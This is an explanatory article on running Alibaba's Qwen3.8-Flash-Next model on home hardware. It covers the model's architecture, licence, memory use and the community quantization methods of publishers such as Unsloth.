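# Running Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next Locally: Community Quantization, Hardware and Developer Reception

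## The August 2026 release and the basic ideas behind running a model at home

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a language model from Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba. It takes in text, images and video and produces text. Qwen released it on August 26, 2026 as an experimental preview of the design planned for its next generation of models, Qwen4, and put the files online for anyone to download. The full-precision files total about 355 GB, far more than the memory of almost any personal computer. Other publishers offered compressed versions on the day of the release. The smallest was 72.5 GB, which fits in the memory of some high-end desktops and laptops.

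### Parameters, tokens and experts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, the model calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The program running it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The calculation uses numbers called parameters, or weights, which are set during training and stay fixed afterwards, so anyone with a copy of them and a suitable program can run the model without the developer's help. "Open weights" means that the developer has published the weights, but not necessarily the training data, which developers often keep private. What people may do with the weights depends on the licence.

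Qwen's model card, the technical description that accompanies the files, lists 125 billion parameters for the main model, of which about 6 billion are active for any one token. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF*, the download page for the best-known compressed versions, reproduces the card. Only a fraction of the parameters are active because the model uses a design called a mixture of experts. Each of its 48 layers contains 512 small sub-networks, called experts. For every token, the layer uses ten selected experts and one that always runs, while the rest are idle. The next token may need a different ten, so all 512 have to stay available. The model therefore needs the storage of a large model but only the arithmetic of a small one, which suits computers with plenty of memory and a modest processor. A further 51 billion parameters are in a lookup table outside the experts.

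### From countdown to download

ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing models, posted a countdown on August 25. Late that evening, a Chinese news flash from DoNews, *阿里千问Qwen3.8-Flash-Next模型将于8月26日23时开源* (2026), gave the release time as 23:00 Beijing time the next day, or 15:00 UTC. About a day before the weights were released, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, listed the main specifications as 125 billion parameters, another 51 billion in the table, and 6 billion active per token. On the afternoon of August 26, *Alibaba’s Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet TechNode, still reported that Qwen had disclosed no details of the model's specifications or performance. All three figures in the forum post match the model card.

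Alibaba's publicity ran slightly ahead of schedule. At 21:03, 凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Flash，开源下一代Qwen4模型架构雏形* (2026) reported the launch under the name Qwen3.8-Flash, with a price of 1 yuan per million input tokens and 3 yuan per million output tokens. Qwen3.8-Flash is the paid service on Alibaba's own servers. Qwen's model card, reproduced in SautronH20's *Lexia.V0.05*, describes it as the official version based on Flash-Next, with additions such as built-in tools and room for a million tokens of text by default. People who run the model at home use Flash-Next itself, which handles 262,144 tokens by default.

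Qwen had announced the weights in two formats, BF16 and FP8. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits, or two bytes, and is the full-precision version that publishers compare their compressed versions against. At two bytes each, 125 billion plus 51 billion parameters take up 352 GB, close to the 355 GB that Unsloth gives as the total size. FP8 uses 8 bits per number, so it takes roughly half the space, which is still too much for a home machine.

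Qwen said it was releasing the model early so that developers could prepare for the full Qwen4 family. Programs that run language models need code for each new kind of layer, and this model introduced several. Qwen had earlier released Qwen3-Next as a similar preview for Qwen3.5, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), which announced same-day support for the new model in SGLang, a program for serving models. Qwen labels the new architecture "qwen4_exp" on its page at Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models.

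The Qwen4 family that followed has been only partly open. On November 16, Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters and closed weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). In early December, it released the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B with open weights. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes the smaller model as designed for local use. The model's name indicates 35 billion parameters, with 3 billion active.

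### Making the model fit

Quantization means storing each of a model's weights with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values but four bits only 16, so each weight has to be rounded to one of a few values. This makes the file smaller, but the model's predictions then differ somewhat from the original's. How much they differ depends on which weights the publisher rounds most coarsely, and publishers compete to make that choice well.

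Most people who run quantized models at home use llama.cpp, an open-source program that Georgi Gerganov started in 2023, or an application built on it. Llama.cpp runs on ordinary processors, graphics cards and Apple's chips. It reads a file format called GGUF, which stores the model's weights with the settings and vocabulary needed to use them.

Whether a model runs comfortably depends on how much memory the computer has. In an ordinary PC, the processor has its own memory (RAM) and the graphics card has a separate pool (VRAM) that is faster but usually much smaller. A model too big for the card has to be stored partly in RAM, which is slower. Some machines instead have unified memory, a single pool that the processor and graphics chip share. These include Apple's Macs, Nvidia's DGX Spark (a small desktop machine with 128 GB) and computers with AMD's Strix Halo chip. Such machines have become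 popular for large models because the graphics chip can use most of the pool.

A model answers a prompt in two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, the program processes many tokens of the user's prompt at once, so its speed depends mostly on how fast the chip calculates. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time and has to read the active weights from memory again for each token. Six billion active weights take up 12 GB at 16 bits, so a machine that reads 300 GB per second from memory could generate at most 25 tokens per second. At four bits, the weights take up 3 GB and the limit rises to 100 tokens per second. Real speeds are lower because the machine has to read other data too. This is why quantization makes a model faster as well as smaller, and why a model with few active parameters suits machines with large but fairly slow memory.

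### Unsloth and the other publishers

Companies and individuals outside Qwen, whom developers call community quantizers, made the small files. They download the official weights, convert them to a format such as GGUF, compress them to a range of sizes and upload the results with instructions. A user then picks the largest file their machine can hold.

Unsloth is among the best known of them. The brothers Daniel and Michael Han founded the company, which first drew attention with software for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data. It now also publishes quantized versions of most major open models and develops Unsloth Desktop, an open-source application for running and training models locally. In its guide, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, Unsloth thanks Qwen, the model's developer, for "day zero access", which let it have files ready for the release. The guide lists ten compressed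 versions, from 72.5 GB to 188.2 GB, and recommends a machine with 96 GB of memory for the smaller ones. On its download page, Unsloth also claims that its files are more accurate than its competitors', but its measurements need to be read with caution because it has an interest in the result.

Users began trying the files almost at once. On August 26, Simon Willison, a developer who writes a widely read blog about language models, noted in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Willison, 2026) that he was trying the 72.5 GB version and a 78.9 GB one on a DGX Spark. More cautious users had a short wait. In an early Japanese edition of its guide, Unsloth wrote that the model would "soon" run in Unsloth Desktop and in llama.cpp, through changes Unsloth had proposed to that program.

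Other publishers followed, some targeting different hardware. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-AWQ*, from yobo2u, uses AWQ, a method that protects the weights with the most influence on the model's output. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-NVFP4*, from lesj0610, uses NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. A file labeled "4-bit" may store some parts at a different precision. SGLang's deployment page, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, covers an NVFP4 version of 126 GiB (about 135 GB) that stores the lookup table at 8 bits and is too large for a single DGX Spark. Not every repository is a separate piece of work. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF*, from Hagwell, uses Unsloth's description and file names.

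### Qwen's own scores

The main argument for going to this trouble is Qwen's benchmark results. Qwen reports a score of 58.7 on DeepSWE 1.1, which tests the model as a coding agent. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests models on real problems in existing software projects, it reports 62.5, compared with 53.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest setting. The table shows selected scores from the model card, with a dash where Qwen lists none.

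| Test | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Claude Opus 4.6 (Max) | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 (coding agent) | 58.7 | – | 42.2 | 54.4 | 16.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro (coding agent) | 62.5 | 53.4 | 61.7 | 56.0 | 55.8 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (writing whole projects) | 48.1 | 47.6 | 42.3 | 54.2 | 41.1 |
| JobBench (professional tasks) | 55.7 | 36.6 | 33.4 | 41.3 | 27.6 |
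| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.7 | 91.3 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 90.3 |
| HLE (expert questions in many fields) | 35.9 | 40.0 | 30.8 | 33.8 | 34.7 |

The 9.1-point lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro is weaker evidence than it looks because the two scores come from different versions of the test. According to the card's footnotes, Qwen corrected faulty tasks in the benchmark and re-ran the other models on the corrected set, but used the officially published score for Opus. For DeepSWE, Qwen ran the models in two harnesses (programs that give a model its tools and carry out its commands) and reported the higher result.

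Some press coverage went further than the card. 凤凰网 described the model as better than Opus 4.6 and close to the newer Opus 4.8, but the card has no column for Opus 4.8, and the only leads the article quantifies are over Opus 4.6. The article also repeats Alibaba's statement that training cost nearly 90% less than for Qwen3.7-Plus, a 397-billion-parameter model. Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, pointed out on the day of the release that the scores were Alibaba's own.

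For someone choosing a model to run at home, the comparison with Qwen3.8-27B probably matters more than the one with Claude. Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters in total, so it needs a fraction of the memory that Flash-Next does. It comes within a point of Flash-Next on SWE-bench Pro but falls far behind on DeepSWE and JobBench. However, a version of Flash-Next compressed to a fifth of its original size may not match the original's scores.

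### What the licence permits

Qwen published the model under its own Qwen Community License 1.0 (tagged "qwen-community-1.0" on Hugging Face), though some developers would have preferred the more familiar Apache 2.0. The licence's basic grant allows anyone to use, copy, modify, distribute, sublicense, sell, host and fine-tune the model free of charge, provided they include the copyright and permission notice with every copy or substantial portion.

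Two further conditions concern businesses. A company that uses the model or a derivative in a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than US$20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name prominently in the product's interface. A company also needs a separate licence from Qwen before any commercial use if it or any of its affiliates offers "Model as a Service" or an "AI Work Assistant". "Model as a Service" means giving outsiders access to a language model, for instance through a paid interface, with meaningful control over its inputs. An "AI Work Assistant" is an independent product designed mainly for AI-assisted coding or office work. Translation tools, shopping assistants and AI features inside products with another main purpose do not count. Companies in either business may still use the model internally, as long as no third party gets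 access to the model, its outputs or its capabilities.

These conditions don't apply to most home users. The general grant covers a programmer who runs the model on a Mac to write code for clients, because the programmer is using an assistant rather than selling one. A start-up that wants to sell a coding assistant built on the model has to ask Qwen first, however small the company is, because the user and revenue thresholds apply only to displaying the name. Constantin also warned that the licence may not qualify for the open-source exemption in the European Union's AI Act.

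A quantized file is a modified copy of the weights, and the licence expressly lets quantizers make and distribute such copies, even for money, as long as the notice stays attached. Unlike Apache 2.0, it does not require them to document their changes to files. Offering a file for download also seems to fall outside "Model as a Service", which the licence defines as providing access to a running model or to fine-tuning. If the same publisher or an affiliate starts selling access to a hosted model, the publisher would need a separate licence from Qwen for commercial use, including for the quantized versions, because the requirement extends to derivative works.

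## How the model's parts take up memory

Publishers list Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at 125, 176, 177 or 180 billion parameters, and its full-precision files at 355 or 360 GB. Qwen's headline figure of 125 billion covers only the main model, and publishers differ in which of the other parts they add. Some parts have to be in fast memory for every token, while a table holding more than a quarter of the parameters takes up over 100 GB but supplies only a few kilobytes per token.

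### The competing totals

The main model has 125 billion parameters, and its lookup table, called the n-gram table, has 51 billion. The model card that Unsloth reproduces also lists 4 billion in a layer for multi-token prediction (MTP). This layer speeds up generation by drafting several tokens ahead for the main model to check, but the model can run without it. The three parts total 180 billion parameters, the figure given in vumpt's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next — GGUF*, a page offering a 4-bit version. Without the MTP layer, the total is 176 billion, the figure the research firm SemiAnalysis uses. Atomic Chat, another publisher of compressed files, gives both 176 and 177 billion in its *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF*, probably because of rounding.

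Tenten's *Qwen Opens Its Qwen4 Architecture Bet Before the Model Family Arrives* (2026) gives the total size of Qwen's weight files, taken from their index, as 359,999,963,128 bytes. At two bytes per parameter, that is 180.0 billion parameters. The deployment page for vLLM, a program for serving models, lists the same size as 335.28 GiB. A GiB is about 7% larger than a gigabyte.

Unsloth's figure of 355 GB appears to leave out the MTP layer, which Unsloth offers as a separate download. The layer takes up 5.23 GB at 16 bits if it shares the main model's vocabulary matrices, and subtracting that from 360 GB leaves 354.8 GB. A version with its own copies of those matrices takes up 7.77 GB, or 3.9 billion parameters, which is probably the source of the card's "4B". Qwen's files therefore seem to contain about 2.6 billion MTP parameters, and the main model, with its image encoder, comes to slightly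 over 126 billion.

| Part | Parameters stored | Size at 16 bits | Parameters used for one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 121 billion | 242 GB | 2.6 billion |
| Rest of the main model, with image encoder | about 5 billion | about 10 GB | 3–4 billion |
| N-gram table | 51.2 billion | 102 GB | 2,560 |
| MTP layer | 2.6 billion | 5 GB | optional |
| Total | 180 billion | 360 GB | about 6 billion |

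### The experts

Two thirds of all the parameters are in the experts. Each expert consists of three matrices. Two of them turn a list of 2,560 numbers, the model's internal representation of a token, into lists of 640 numbers. The expert combines those lists, and the third matrix turns the result back into 2,560 numbers. Each matrix has 2,560 × 640 weights, so one expert has about 4.9 million. The total for the whole model is:

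48 layers × 512 experts × 3 matrices × 2,560 × 640 = 120.8 billion

The one expert per layer that always runs adds another 0.2 billion. vLLM's page describes the model as having 125 billion parameters "including" the n-gram table, which could be read to mean that the table is part of the 125 billion. These counts rule that out, because only 74 billion would be left for everything else.

The model's experts hold 121 billion parameters. Eleven experts per layer run for each token, and across all layers these have 2.6 billion parameters, about 2% of the total. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Qwen 4 - Preview) vs 3.8 27B*, a user's analysis on the model's Hugging Face page, gives the same two parameter counts, based on the configuration file and weight index.

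A small component called a router scores all 512 experts and selects the ten with the highest scores. It needs the output of the preceding layers to do this, so a program cannot tell far in advance which experts a token will require. At 16 bits, the selected experts amount to over 5 GB of weights per token, scattered across 242 GB. All the experts need to be in memory that the processor can read quickly.

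The other active parameters are in parts that every token uses, mainly the attention layers (about 2.7 billion) and the matrix that scores each possible next token (0.6 billion). These parts account for more than half of the computation but take up little memory, so compressing them saves little space. Halving the precision of the experts removes 121 GB, while halving it for everything else in the main model removes about 5 GB.

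Some of the remaining weights belong to Gated Residual, Qwen's change to the path that carries information from layer to layer. It widens this path into four parallel branches, and small gates control what each layer takes from them and adds to them. Gated Residual has little effect on how much memory a home user needs.

### One lookup in the n-gram table

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. For example, "New York City" is a 3-gram if each word is one token. The table stores learned information about pairs and triples of tokens, such as common phrases, so that the model can retrieve it directly. LMSYS describes the lookup in detail.

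At "City", the program takes the last two tokens, "York City", and the last three, "New York City". It applies eight hash functions to the pair and another eight to the triple. Each hash function is a fixed calculation that turns its input into the number of a row in the table, so the program gets 16 row numbers.

The program then fetches the 16 rows. Each row contains 160 values, so end to end they form a list of 2,560, the same length as the model's internal representation of a token.

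At the second of the 48 layers, the network compares this list with its current representation of the text and calculates a gate value for each of the four residual branches. It puts the retrieved information through another matrix calculation and multiplies the result by these gates, so it can reduce the contribution of a phrase that does not fit the context. A short filter then mixes in results from a few preceding tokens, and the network adds the result to its representation. The other layers do not use the table.

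Besides the 51 billion parameters, the model card gives the figure "20,000,000" for the table. That matches 51.2 billion parameters if each of the 16 hash functions has its own 20 million rows, since 16 × 20 million × 160 is 51.2 billion. The table is far too small to give every phrase a separate row. The vocabulary's 248,320 entries can form almost 62 billion pairs, so many pairs share each row. The eight hash functions reduce the resulting confusion because two pairs that share a row under one function usually have different rows under the others.

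At 16 bits, the table occupies 102.4 GB, or 95.4 GiB. It accounts for 29% of the 176 billion parameters. SemiAnalysis's figure of more than 40% of the model without the MTP layer is the table's size relative to the 125-billion-parameter main model.

For each token, the model reads only 2,560 values from the table, or 5,120 bytes at 16 bits, compared with about 12 GB of active weights from the rest of the model. Atomic Chat reports 2.7 KB per token for its compressed 39 GB table. A table of that size has about 6 bits per value, which would make the figure closer to 1.9 KB, but the difference doesn't matter in practice.

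The row numbers also depend only on the tokens, so a program can start fetching the rows as soon as it has the latest token, while the first layer is still running. This is why some programs can leave the table in slower memory or on an SSD, which would be far too slow for the experts.

Qwen's technical report, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026), describes how the team chose the position. The team trained smaller test models with the same table at seven depths, and two more with the table split between two layers. The average score on nine benchmarks was 45.4 without a table and 47.9 with one at the second layer, the best of the nine arrangements. The other eight scored between 46.6 and 47.8, so depth made only a modest difference. The second layer also had a practical advantage, because the model could fetch rows from the table while the first layer ran.

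The models with a table had more parameters than the one without, so this comparison cannot show that a table is a better use of space than more experts. Qwen tested that separately by removing experts to make room for the table, keeping the total constant, and found no clear improvement on benchmarks. For a home user, the table's advantage is therefore that its parameters can be stored outside fast memory and read with little overhead. If all 180 billion parameters had to fit in the same fast memory, Qwen's results would give little reason to prefer a table to more experts.

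Larger tables brought diminishing returns as well. Qwen tried sizes from 20 to 200 times the ordinary vocabulary, this time without removing experts. The model's average prediction error kept falling, but its score on the MATH benchmark peaked at 37.4 with the smallest of these tables and fell to 35.3 with the largest. Chinese benchmarks were an exception, and C-Eval rose from 71.8 to 74.9 over the same range. The released table, with 20 million rows per hash function, appears to be about 80 times the size of the vocabulary.

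### Gated DeltaNet: a memory of fixed size

A model's weights take up the same space however long the text is. The model also needs working memory for the text itself, and the amount depends partly on the design of its attention layers. Attention lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes the current one. In the standard form, the layer computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and combines their values so that the closest matches count most. To avoid recalculating the keys and values, programs store them in the KV cache, which grows with every token.

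Only 12 of Flash-Next's 48 layers keep a growing cache. The layers come in groups of four, and the first three in each group use Gated DeltaNet, which replaces the cache with a fixed-size grid of numbers called the state. The state is a lossy memory that returns an approximate value for a given key.

For each token, the layer first multiplies the state S by a number α between 0 and 1, so that older information fades. It then looks up what S returns for the new key k and subtracts this from the new value v to get the error, e = v − Sᵀk. Next, it adds β·k·eᵀ to S, where β, also between 0 and 1, sets how strongly to write. Finally, it reads the updated state with the query q, as Sᵀq. Because the layer writes only the error, a repeated key corrects the existing entry instead of adding a second copy. The network calculates α and β from each token.

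Each DeltaNet layer has 48 of these grids, each 128 by 128. Across 36 layers, they contain 28.3 million numbers, which take up 57 MB at 16 bits per number or 113 MB at 32 bits. Their size is the same after ten tokens as after 262,144. Servers may keep several copies. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next NVFP4 on 2× NVIDIA DGX Spark (GB10) with SGLang* (pocharlies, 2026) reports about 0.1 GB per copy and five copies for each simultaneous request when MTP is on.

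A state of fixed size cannot preserve every detail of a long text, such as an exact line of code from 100,000 tokens earlier, so the fourth layer in each group keeps direct access to individual tokens. Qwen compared this design with two alternatives in test models of 25 billion parameters. The DeltaNet mixture averaged 53.8 on nine benchmarks, against 49.9 for a model with standard attention in every layer and 51.2 for a model that replaced the DeltaNet layers with ones that could access only the previous 128 tokens. Saving memory did not reduce accuracy in this test, though Qwen trained these models on texts of at most 32,000 tokens, well short of the released model's limit.

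### Qwen Sparse Attention: keep everything, read a little

The remaining 12 layers use Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA). They store a key and a value for every token, as standard attention does, but read only a small selection of them at each step.

A lightweight component called the indexer makes the selection. It produces an extra, smaller key of 128 numbers for each token, then averages the keys in each block of four tokens into one index key. For the current token, it produces four small queries, compares each with every index key and scores each block by adding up the positive matches. It selects the 512 highest-scoring blocks, which contain 2,048 tokens. The layer also includes up to three recent tokens that do not yet fill a block, for a maximum of 2,051. It then performs ordinary attention on these tokens, using their original keys and values.

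The choice of blocks changes with every token, so a passage that was irrelevant to one token may be needed for the next. The program therefore has to keep all the keys and values. QSA reduces reading and arithmetic but slightly increases storage, because the index keys need space too.

The work of generating each token still grows with the length of the text, although SemiAnalysis suggests it becomes constant once the 2,048-token limit applies. The indexer has to scan all the index keys, which take up 768 bytes per token of text across all 12 layers. At 262,144 tokens, it scans 192 MiB, and the layers then read about 48 MiB of keys and values. The user's analysis on Hugging Face gives the same total, roughly 240 MiB per generated token. Without QSA, the layers would read the entire 6 GiB cache at that length.

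Qwen added QSA late in training to limit the accuracy loss that skipping more than 99% of a long text could cause. It first trained the indexer alone to imitate the existing model's attention pattern, then trained the indexer and model together on about 200 billion tokens. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that the QSA version averaged 76.8 on eight general benchmarks, compared with 75.9 for a version that kept full attention.

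The evidence on long texts is mixed within the model's normal limit. On MRCR, which tests whether a model can tell apart several similar items hidden in a long conversation, QSA scored 93.0 and full attention 94.2 at 256,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, both scores were much lower, at 40.5 for QSA and 30.7 for full attention. On RULER, another set of retrieval tests, the two were within 0.2 points of each other up to 256,000 tokens. These are Qwen's measurements of the full-precision model, so they don't show how well the indexer selects blocks after quantization.

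### The size of the KV cache

The model card contains everything needed to calculate the cache. Only the 12 QSA layers count. Each stores both a key and a value, for two heads (parallel sets of keys and values), with 256 numbers per head and two bytes per number:

12 layers × 2 × 2 heads × 256 × 2 bytes = 24,576 bytes per token

The cache takes 24 KiB per token, or 6.4 GB at the full length of 262,144 tokens. The 24 query heads share two key-value heads, and the cache would be 12 times as large if each query head had its own keys and values. If all 48 layers had the same kind of cache as the QSA layers, it would be four times as large, or nearly 26 GB at full length.

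Pocharlies's figures from a working system agree with the calculation. With the model split across two DGX Spark machines, the cache took up 12 KB per token on each.

The index keys bring the total to 24.75 KiB per token if the program stores only one key for every four tokens, as LMSYS says SGLang does. The next table includes these keys, assumes 16-bit storage and a single conversation, and leaves out the fixed DeltaNet state.

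| Length of text in tokens | KV cache with index keys |
|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.2 GB |
| 32,768 | 0.8 GB |
| 131,072 | 3.3 GB |
| 262,144 | 6.6 GB |
| 1,000,000 (with extended context) | 25.3 GB |

Running several long conversations at once multiplies these amounts, because each needs its own cache except where the program can share the cache for identical opening text. Storing the cache at 8 bits roughly halves its size, and vLLM's recommended commands for Nvidia hardware do this for both the main cache and the index keys.

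For a single user, the cache is less than a tenth of the size of the smallest compressed weight file, even at the full 262,144 tokens. It is also smaller than the cache of Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller related model, which has 16 standard attention layers and needs 64 KiB per token, or about 17 GB at the same length. Compared with the 27B model, Flash-Next needs far more memory for its weights but about 10 GB less for its cache at full length.

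## How the compressed files are made, and why the "1-bit" version is 72.5 GB

The weights take up far more memory than the KV cache, so publishers make the model fit mainly by compressing the weights. Unsloth calls its smallest file, UD-IQ1_S, a 1-bit version. The file is 72.5 GB, although its roughly 177 billion weights would take up only 22 GB at one bit each. Most of the difference comes from the shapes of this model's matrices, which do not suit llama.cpp's smallest number formats.

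### Rounding weights in blocks

Llama.cpp compresses weights in blocks. In the simplest formats, a block is a run of 32 neighbouring weights in one row of a matrix. The program stores one scale for the whole block and a small integer for each weight. To recover a weight, it multiplies the two:

w ≈ q × s

Here w is the weight, q its integer and s the scale. Unsloth's *Unsloth Dynamic 3.0 GGUFs* gives this formula for Q4_0, a format with 4-bit integers from −8 to 7. Suppose the weight furthest from zero in a block is −0.048. The program divides it by −8 to get a scale of 0.006, then divides every weight in the block by the scale and rounds to the nearest integer. The table shows the result for five of the block's 32 weights.

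| Original weight | Divided by 0.006 | Stored integer | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.048 | −8.00 | −8 | −0.048 | 0 |
| 0.013 | 2.17 | 2 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 0.031 | 5.17 | 5 | 0.030 | 0.001 |
| −0.007 | −1.17 | −1 | −0.006 | 0.001 |
| 0.002 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |

The 32 integers take up 128 bits and the scale another 16, which makes 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. At full precision the block would need 512 bits.

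One unusually large weight can make the other weights in its block less accurate. If this block also contained −0.48, the scale would rise to 0.06. Three of the five weights in the table would then become zero, and 0.031 would come back as 0.06. Small blocks limit the error to a few weights, but every block needs its own scale, which takes up space.

The more elaborate formats, K-quants such as Q4_K and i-quants such as IQ2_XXS, use blocks of 256 weights, with finer scales for groups inside each block. To get below two bits per weight, i-quants encode weights in groups instead of storing a separate integer for each. IQ1_S replaces each group of eight weights with one of 2,048 fixed patterns of −1, 0 and 1. Identifying the pattern takes 11 bits, or 1.375 bits per weight, and the scales and a small offset bring the total to 1.5625. Eight such values can form 6,561 patterns, so the program often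 has to use an approximate match.

The number in a format's name is its nominal bit count, but the number in a file's name applies to only some of the file's contents. "UD" stands for Unsloth Dynamic.

### The importance matrix

A layer multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the results, so a rounding error changes the output more when the weight's inputs are usually large. To find the weights with large inputs, a publisher runs sample text, called the calibration corpus, through the full-precision model and records the average squared input for each column of each weight matrix. This record is called the importance matrix, or imatrix.

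When llama.cpp compresses a block, it then looks for the scale and integers that keep the weighted error small, roughly:

Σ aⱼ (wⱼ − s·qⱼ)²

where aⱼ is the importance recorded for weight j. In the block above, suppose the weight 0.013 has an importance of 100 and the other four in the table have an importance of 1. With the scale of 0.006, their weighted error adds up to 106 millionths. With a scale of 0.0065, the program recovers 0.013 exactly and the sum falls to about 13 millionths, even though the errors on the other weights are larger overall. The file stays the same size, because only the stored values change.

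The statistics depend on the text, and publishers choose very different texts. According to the description reproduced in Guile's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF*, the prolific publisher bartowski used 583 chunks of 512 tokens, about 300,000 tokens in all. Conversations with tool calls and reasoning make up 63% of the chunks, and ordinary prose the rest. BatiAI, a Korean company, reports in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next GGUF* that it had described a previous corpus as a mixture of code, English, Korean and Chinese, then measured it and found that only 0.51% was Korean. About 20% of the characters in its corpus for this model are Korean.

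Bartowski also put the sample text into the model's chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the model's. Unsloth argues that plain text alone is a poor choice for chat models because their input normally includes this markup.

Mixture-of-experts models add another difficulty, because an expert produces statistics only when the router selects it. Atomic Chat ran 4,000 chunks of 512 tokens through the full-precision model and missed seven of its 24,576 experts, six in the first layer and one in the last. An earlier run with 1,200 chunks missed about twice as many. Two runs on one collection of text cannot establish Atomic Chat's conclusion that no amount of text would reach the remaining seven. Missing seven experts is unlikely to matter much.

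The short chunks may be a bigger weakness. Qwen Sparse Attention skips parts of a text only when it is longer than about 2,048 tokens, so Atomic Chat's and bartowski's statistics both come from passages the model could read in full. Neither set covers the conditions of a long coding session.

### Unsloth's Dynamic method

An importance matrix improves the rounding within a format, but someone still has to choose a format for each weight matrix. Llama.cpp's standard recipes use fixed rules, while Unsloth's Dynamic method chooses the formats separately for each model. Unsloth first used the method to compress selected layers of mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-R1. Version 2.0 extended it to all kinds of models and to every layer that llama.cpp can compress. Unsloth's notes describe the aim of the selection, but not the rule for picking a format.

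The idea works well for a model like Flash-Next because its sensitive parts are small. qtum's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next GGUF* lists which parts it protects and why. The routers stay at 32 bits per weight, because an error there sends a token to the wrong experts. The 48 routers have 63 million weights in total, so they take up only 0.25 GB even at 32 bits. The shared experts, which run for every token, get 8 bits. The Gated DeltaNet and Gated Residual weights are stored at 32 bits. Qwen published the model at 16 bits, so storing these weights at 32 adds size but no information.

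Version 3.0 came out in August 2026 with Unsloth's files for Qwen3.8-27B. Unsloth says it has a new calibration corpus aimed at agentic coding, chat and multilingual text, better layer selection, and "many more quantization techniques", which Unsloth does not name in the release notes. The gains were mostly in the small files, and Unsloth kept using version 2.0 for the larger 27B files. Unsloth also credits version 3.0 on its download page for Flash-Next.

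Unsloth says it made the 3.0 files without any retraining, and that it does not train on its calibration corpus. Some developers use quantization-aware training (QAT), which trains a model further while simulating the rounding, so that the model loses less accuracy when its weights are rounded. A related method, quantization-aware distillation (QAD), trains the compressed model to imitate the original. Both methods need far more computation than rounding alone and can overfit the model to the training text. Unsloth has published its importance matrix, so other people can use it to make their own files.

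A publisher can still overfit without training, by tuning the rounding to one kind of text and then testing on the same kind. Unsloth criticized other publishers for this when it released version 2.0, noting that many used Wikipedia articles for both calibration and accuracy tests. For version 3.0, it reports tests on text it kept out of the calibration corpus.

In November 2026, Unsloth released version 3.1 for Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 and Flash-Next. Unsloth claims 10–15% higher accuracy and 50% lower token use than other publishers' files of the same size. Outsiders can test the new files, but the announcement gives results without explaining what changed in the method. The statement about retraining appears only in the notes for 3.0.

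### Three obstacles in this model

Flash-Next removes much of the choice that such methods depend on, because llama.cpp's small formats do not fit two of the model's largest parts. Atomic Chat documents this problem and two others.

Developers call an expert's three matrices "gate", "up" and "down", in that order. The down matrix restores the original length of 2,560 numbers. Llama.cpp stores every row as a whole number of blocks. A row of a gate or up matrix has 2,560 weights, which fill exactly ten blocks of 256. A row of a down matrix has only 640, enough for two and a half blocks, so it can't be stored in blocks of that size.

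The K-quants and i-quants with 256-weight blocks therefore cannot store the down matrices, so llama.cpp substitutes a format with 32-weight blocks. A publisher who asks for IQ2_XXS, at about 2 bits per weight, gets IQ4_NL at 4.5 bits, and one who asks for Q6_K gets Q8_0 at 8.5 bits. The down matrices contain 40 billion weights, 23% of the model, and Atomic Chat says the lowest precision available for them is 4.25 bits.

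The same substitution also makes files in the middle of the range larger. vumpt's Q4_K_M file is about 120 GB because, according to its description, parts of the experts fall back to Q5_0 or Q8_0. bartowski's Q4_K_M is almost the same size, at 119.6 GB, which averages 5.4 bits per weight even though most people would call the file 4-bit.

There are no statistics for the n-gram table. Its rows have 160 values, so they also need a format with blocks of 32. BatiAI gives the table's size in each substitute format: 28.8 GB in IQ4_NL, 35.2 GB in Q5_0 and 54.4 GB in Q8_0.

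The quantizer also has to round all 51 billion values in the table without statistics showing which matter most. Llama.cpp collects those statistics from the inputs to matrix multiplications, but it only fetches rows from the table and never multiplies by it. A larger corpus therefore cannot help, as Atomic Chat points out.

The available tests suggest that compressing the table does little harm at four bits and above. Atomic Chat built two otherwise identical versions with the table at 6 and at 8.5 bits. Their KL divergence, which measures how far a compressed model's predictions are from the original's, differed by 0.0005, about the size of the measurement error. qtum compressed the table further, from Q8_0 to Q4_0, and reports no loss. Its published tests use only 12 chunks of 512 tokens from Wikipedia, so they could miss a small loss, or a larger one that affects only code or Chinese.

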